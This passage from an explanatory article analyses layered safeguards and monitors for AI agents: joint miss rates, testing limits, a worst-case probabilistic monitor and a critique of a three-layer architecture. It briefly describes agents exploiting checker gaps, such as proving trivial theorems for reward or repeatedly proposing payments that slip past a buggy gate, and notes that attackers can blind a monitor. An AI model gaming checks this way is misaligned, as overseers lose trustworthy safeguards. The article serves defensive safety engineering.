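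The train puzzle can be read the same way. Helff and colleagues' simple checker tested only whether an answer sorted the listed trains correctly, so the shortcuts passed. Its specification didn't require a general rule. A model that writes both a formal statement and its proof can exploit a similar gap. If the reward depends only on whether the kernel accepts the proof, a trivially true statement, like the one in which subtraction stops at zero, gets the same reward as a useful theorem and takes less work.

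Soundness also depends on the checker's code and platform, and a search can trigger faults there that ordinary use almost never would. The gate that stored amounts as 32-bit numbers failed only for payments above 21 million. An honest agent might propose such a payment once every few years, but an agent that has learned that these payments go through could propose one every day.

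## How can dependence between layers be tested and reduced?

Even if nobody is searching for gaps, a company needs to know how many ordinary bad payments get past every layer. It can run known bad payments through all the layers and count the ones that none of them catches. If the count is zero, the joint miss rate may be low, or the test may have been too small to include a payment that every layer misses.

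### What a clean test shows

If the joint miss rate is J, the chance of seeing no joint misses in n independently chosen bad cases is (1 − J)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when J is about 3/n, so a clean test gives a 95% upper limit of roughly 3/n. The limit rises with each joint miss that the test does find:

| Joint misses found | 95% upper limit with 560 bad cases | Bad cases needed to support a limit of 10⁻⁴ |
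|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 30,000 |
| 1 | 0.8% | 47,000 |
| 2 | 1.1% | 63,000 |

The last row applies to the largest stack Yang tested. Its rules and four judges all missed the same two of 560 harmful actions, or 0.36%, but the true rate could plausibly be three times as high. In one of the three collections, which had 129 harmful actions, no judge missed any action that the rules also missed. But the rules missed only eight actions there, so even a judge that independently missed one in ten would probably have missed at most one of those eight. The absence of joint misses is therefore weak evidence that the layers fail independently.

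Suppose the invoice company's agent proposes 1,000 bad payments a year, and the company will accept one getting through every ten years. The joint miss rate must then be no higher than 10⁻⁴, and testing for that rate requires 30,000 bad test payments without a joint miss. A stack that just meets the target would fail this test 95% of the time, and one with a tenth of the target miss rate would still fail about a quarter of the time. The test payments must also resemble real ones and differ from one another, since a hundred copies of one duplicate invoice provide little more evidence than a single copy.

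Testing each layer separately takes fewer cases, but multiplying the miss rates gives the joint rate only if the layers miss independently, and checking that takes about as much testing as the independence assumption was meant to avoid. A few hundred cases can show that a layer misses about 1%, and multiplying two such rates gives 10⁻⁴. With a miss correlation φ of only 0.01, the joint rate would be about twice that. To tell 10⁻⁴ from 2 × 10⁻⁴, the company would again need tens of thousands of cases.

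### Why very low failure rates are out of reach

The same problem is far worse for aircraft controls and other systems on which lives depend. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered a system whose probability of failure must not exceed 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. A system at that limit fails about once in 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.1 million years. Engineers running 10,000 copies in parallel would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

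Finding and fixing faults doesn't shorten testing time enough. Butler and Finelli took six programs from an earlier experiment and extrapolated the fall in each program's failure rate as programmers removed faults. If a program received one input a minute in use and tests ran a thousand times faster, finding the last fault that had to be removed to reach the target failure rate would take between 19 and 66 years, depending on the program.

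The estimated reliability of a voting system depends heavily on whether its programs are assumed to fail independently. Suppose three programs vote once a second, and each gives a wrong answer once in a million runs. If they fail independently, the probability that at least two are wrong together is about 3 × 10⁻¹² per run, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without that assumption, Butler and Finelli put the hourly probability anywhere between zero and about 1%.

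Even a long test can't justify assuming that programs fail independently. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, so independence predicts about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ coincident failures per hour. If the real rate were 10⁻⁷, engineers who tested the system for 100 years would still have a 92% chance of seeing none. They might then conclude that the programs were independent and claim a failure rate over 300 times too low. Experiments like Knight and Leveson's can refute independence when programs fail often enough to observe, but they can't confirm it for very reliable programs.

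They also considered replacing independence with a formula for how often programs fail together. Researchers would have to derive the formula from experiments on less reliable programs, and could not check that it still held for very reliable ones. They saw hope only in a calculation where the chance of a joint failure dropped out or became negligible. Littlewood and Rushby's later bound for a possibly perfect channel is such a calculation, but an assessor must justify the probability that the channel is imperfect, mostly by analysis instead of testing.

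Many AI safeguards have more modest targets. About 300 suitable bad cases without a joint miss are enough to support a claim that the joint miss rate is at most 1%, and a company can collect that many. Butler and Finelli argue that testing cannot support claims about harms so severe that even one in ten million would be too many.

### Limits that need no independence

If two layers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the bad cases, their joint miss rate J always satisfies

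max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ J ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

The upper limit holds because any case that gets past both layers must get past the better one. The lower limit matters only for layers so weak that their miss rates total more than 100%. If one misses 60 of 100 bad payments and the other misses 70, those 130 misses must overlap on at least 30 payments. Two safeguards that each miss 10% could have a joint miss rate anywhere from 0 to 10%. This range can't be narrowed without more information, because the two could miss entirely different cases or exactly the same ones.

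Similarly, when any one of several events would cause harm, the chance that at least one happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. It equals that sum if no two ever happen together.

### Calculating the worst case for an agent

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) uses limits of this kind to decide whether an agent may take an action. In its example, an agent redacts confidential data from file A, combines the result with file B and sends it to an outside company. A classifier gives A a 90% chance of containing confidential data and B a 20% chance. The redaction tool fails 10% of the time.

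The combined file is confidential if B is, or if A is and the redaction failed. If all three events are independent, the chance of a leak is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2, or 27.2%. In the worst case, the redaction fails only when A is confidential, which contributes 10%, and B is confidential only on other occasions, which adds 20%, for a total of 30%. A monitor that blocks any action with a risk of 30% or more would block this one if it used the worst case, but allow it if it assumed independence.

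For longer tasks, the method works as follows:

1. An engineer gives each starting fact a range of probabilities. For a tool's failure rate, the top of the range can come from tests, and with no failures in n trials it is again about 3/n.
2. Fixed rules describe how each command passes on confidentiality. A copy is confidential if the original was, for example.
3. The monitor links the facts in a graph where each new fact depends on at most two others.
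4. It searches for the combination of correlations that makes a violation most likely, within the given ranges. The engineer can narrow the search by stating that two facts are independent, positively correlated or negatively correlated.
5. It blocks the action if the resulting probability reaches a set threshold.

The information in step 4 can change the verdict. If the engineer knows that redaction failures are independent of whether A is confidential, the worst case falls to 9% + 20%, or 29%, and the monitor allows the transfer.

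An exact search has to consider every combination of true and false facts, and 30 facts have more than a billion combinations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore track only the probability of each fact and each pair of facts. They require the table of these probabilities to be positive semidefinite, a condition that every real distribution satisfies. Some tables that meet this condition match no real distribution, so the search covers every real possibility and some impossible ones. The calculated risk can therefore be too high but never too low.

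The researchers tested the method on records of agents' tasks, using randomly generated probabilities and leaving out tasks too complex for the exact calculation. On command-line tasks, the method blocked every action whose exact worst-case risk exceeded the threshold, whether the threshold was 20%, 50% or 80%. A simulation that assumed independence blocked 60%, 70% and 64% of those actions, respectively.

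Independence explained only part of the gap. The simulation drew each probability at random from its range, while the worst case uses the top of the range. When Solko-Breslin and colleagues gave the simulation the top values, it blocked 96%, 83% and 94%. These percentages also measure agreement with the worst-case calculation, because the researchers did not record whether confidential data leaked. They show that the approximation is accurate, but not how many leaks it would prevent.

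Assuming independence can also make a monitor too strict. If confidential files tend to occur together, fewer combined files contain confidential data than if the files were independent. When the researchers declared all the files positively correlated, about 39% of the simulation's blocks at the 20% threshold were unnecessary, compared with 2% for their method. The method took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average for the agents' tasks, but nearly two seconds for a set of more complex problems.

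Assuming the worst case makes a monitor less useful on long tasks. If an agent combines 20 files that each have a 5% chance of being confidential, the chance that at least one is confidential could be as high as 100%, compared with 64% if the files are independent. Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that the calculated risk can approach 100% on long tasks even when every starting probability is small. The monitor would then block almost everything or keep asking a person for approval.

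The guarantee also assumes that attackers can't affect how often the tools fail. This is reasonable if the tools receive only trusted data or can withstand anything an attacker might do to their input, but the researchers tested neither condition. An attacker who knows which format the redaction tool overlooks can raise its failure rate from 10% to 100%. The worst-case risk in the example then rises from 30% to 100%, but the monitor still calculates 30%.

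### How to test a stack

Separate test scores give p₁ and p₂ but not J, so all the layers have to be tested on the same cases. They should also receive only the information they would have in use. In Yang's data, 126 of the 560 harmful actions came with a written description containing a word that revealed the threat, so Yang hid the descriptions from the judges.

Testers also need to run all the layers together, because one layer can change what the next one receives. For example, Alotaibi and Ahmed's attack succeeded more often against six safeguards running together than their separate test results had suggested.

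Recording the result of each rule inside a checker, as well as the final verdict, can reveal why two checkers fail together. Suppose two checkers each block a payment if any of their rules objects. Each has a rule that misses 20% of duplicate invoices, independently of the other checker's rule. For the same 90% of duplicates, another rule in each checker objects anyway. Each checker therefore misses 2% of duplicates, and both miss 0.4%, ten times the 0.04% that multiplying their miss rates would give. The checkers fail together because both rely on their duplicate rules for the same 10% of duplicates, even though those rules err independently.

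*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes how programs with independent internal errors can still fail together, using programs written for a nuclear reactor's protection system. If a program combines several conditions with "or", an error in one can affect the result only when all the others are false. If the others are all false with probability P₀, two such programs fail together about 1/P₀ times as often as the product of their visible failure rates. Knight and Leveson's missile program contained many such combinations, so Bishop suggests that their experiment may have been close to a worst case.

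Researchers found the effect by building versions of the reactor programs in which they could switch individual faults on, then measuring how often each pair of faults caused a joint failure. Some pairs failed together far more often than independence predicts, and others far less often. In some of the pairs that failed together less often, one program's errors always produced a 1 and the other's always produced a 0, so the two could never be wrong at once.

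The invoice company could test its shared inputs in a similar way. In a copy of the system, it could change Birch's account number on the supplier list and submit payments to the new account. If both safeguards approve every payment, they depend on the list. The company could also shut down the server the safeguards share and check that the payment software holds payments. These tests show what a common cause would do but not how often it would occur, so the company needs other evidence, such as records of past changes to the list, to estimate γ in the floor formula.

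The results apply only to the models that produced them, so testers should record which version answered each request. An older version of Claude Opus answered some of Yang's requests, and in 36 of the 50 affected batches the only sign was the response field that names the model. The substitutions were concentrated in one collection, so a comparison between collections would partly have been a comparison between two models.

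Testers should also report results with and without counting escalations to a human as catches. In Yang's test, adding the OpenAI judge to three Claude judges seemed to stop another 21 harmful actions. For eight of them, the judge had only escalated to a human, so a stack without a reviewer would have stopped 13 more, not 21.

### Which differences between layers help?

The best direct evidence is for combining a rule checker with a language model. Their misses overlapped much less than those of two models. The evidence for other ways of making layers differ is weaker or more mixed.

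Separately written specifications seem promising, because testing often leaves specification errors in place. Bishop reports that specification faults made up 12 of the 104 faults in one set of reactor-shutdown programs, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. In another project, carried out by experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland, all seven faults that survived to the final comparison came from gaps or ambiguities in the requirements, and two of those affected two of the three programs.

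But Bishop found it unclear whether writing two specifications reduces shared faults, and the two may not mean the same thing. If one of the company's specifications says the day ends at midnight in London and the other says midnight in New York, the checkers will disagree about whether some payments are late, even though both follow their instructions. More formal notation did reduce gaps and ambiguities. In a later flight-control experiment, the organisers sent every correction to all the teams, and no specification faults remained after unusually thorough testing. Those teams asked an average of 11 questions each, compared with 150 in an earlier NASA experiment, which was enough that it could overload a coordinator.

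A second source of data protects against errors that no improvement to the layers can fix, such as a fraudster's account number on the supplier list. The company could ask the bank for the account holder's name and compare it with the supplier's. Experiments with several versions of a program don't measure how much this helps, because the versions normally receive the same inputs. The extra work for staff is easier to estimate. If harmless spelling differences cause a mismatch for 1% of the 99,000 good payments, staff have to check 990 of them.

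Buying from different suppliers can prevent one faulty update or outage from disabling every layer, but in Yang's test it did little to reduce the errors the judges shared. Bishop likewise found little connection between programming language and the number of shared faults.

Refusing by default means blocking an action unless every layer explicitly approves it. Bishop compares a pair of programs that stops whenever the two disagree, with a group of three that takes a majority vote. Suppose each program has a 90% chance of being free of faults and, in the worst case, all faulty programs fail in the same way. The pair then has a 99% chance of being safe, and the group of three has a 97% chance. If each program has only a 50% chance of being free of faults, those chances fall to 75% and 50%.

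The pair gains this safety by stopping more often. At 90%, there is an 18% chance that exactly one of its programs is faulty, and the pair will then stop whenever that program makes an error. Stopping delays a payment, but a car in traffic may have no safe way to stop. Each extra layer also adds connecting code and can interfere with the others, as Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards did.

### Are three layers structurally required?

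Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that some layers are necessary because they use information that becomes available at different times. Their example is a robot that visits residents in a care home. They start from three premises:

1. **Permission.** The system must check that a plan is allowed before it starts and before it observes its surroundings, because actions may be irreversible. A plan to enter a bathroom with the camera on should fail here.
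2. **Surroundings.** Whether the robot may operate in the current conditions depends on what its sensors detect. A room may be closed for a medical procedure, for example.
3. **Movement.** Whether the robot moves safely depends on what happens as it moves, such as a resident stepping into the corridor.

The proof relies on cases that look identical to a checker. Two runs can have the same plan, but the room is open in one and closed in the other. A checker that reads only the plan must treat them alike, so it either allows the run with the closed room or blocks the run with the open one. The same problem arises when two runs have the same plan and room, but a resident steps in front of the robot in only one of them.

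Bensalem and colleagues then consider each way of merging two of the three layers. If the first two are merged, the combined layer must either assess the surroundings before observing them or check permission too late. If the last two are merged, the movement controller has no settled assessment of the surroundings to rely on. If the first and third are merged, the combined layer must do its two jobs at different times, so they argue that it is really two layers with a hidden boundary.

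The point about identical-looking cases is sound and supports using separate data sources. But the argument does not show that a system needs three separate components. A single program could run three checks at three times, and Bensalem and colleagues would count that as three layers too. They do argue that explicit boundaries make the parts easier to audit, which is a good reason to separate them.

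The first premise is also stronger than its justification supports. If actions are irreversible, the system has to check permission before it acts, but not necessarily before it observes. The payment gate can read the day's total and check the payee in one step, because reading the total moves no money. Requiring permission before observation does make sense for the robot's camera, because observing a resident in the bathroom is itself harmful.

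The robot is safe only if all three requirements hold, so these layers also can't back each other up. Even a perfect permission check can't make up for a failure to notice a resident. With illustrative failure rates of 5%, 10% and 8%, which add up to 23%, the chance that nothing fails is at least 77%. Fewer runs go wrong when the failures happen on the same runs, whereas in a stack of safeguards against the same harm, overlapping failures let more harm through.

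The second lower limit on safety that Bensalem and colleagues give is actually an upper limit. It adds back the chance that each pair of layers fails together but doesn't subtract the chance that all three fail. In their example, it gives 83.0%, more than the 82.6% they calculate as exact, so a regulator who used it as a lower limit would overestimate the robot's safety. A second calculation that they also call exact gives 85.7%, because its inputs imply that the first two layers fail together in 4.3% of runs instead of 2%.

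These estimates are invented, and real ones would be harder to obtain. Standard sampling methods don't apply directly, because each step an agent takes depends on earlier steps and one language model may serve several layers. Bensalem and colleagues therefore present their formulas as targets for future certification, and say that a developer who replaces the model would have to estimate the probabilities again.
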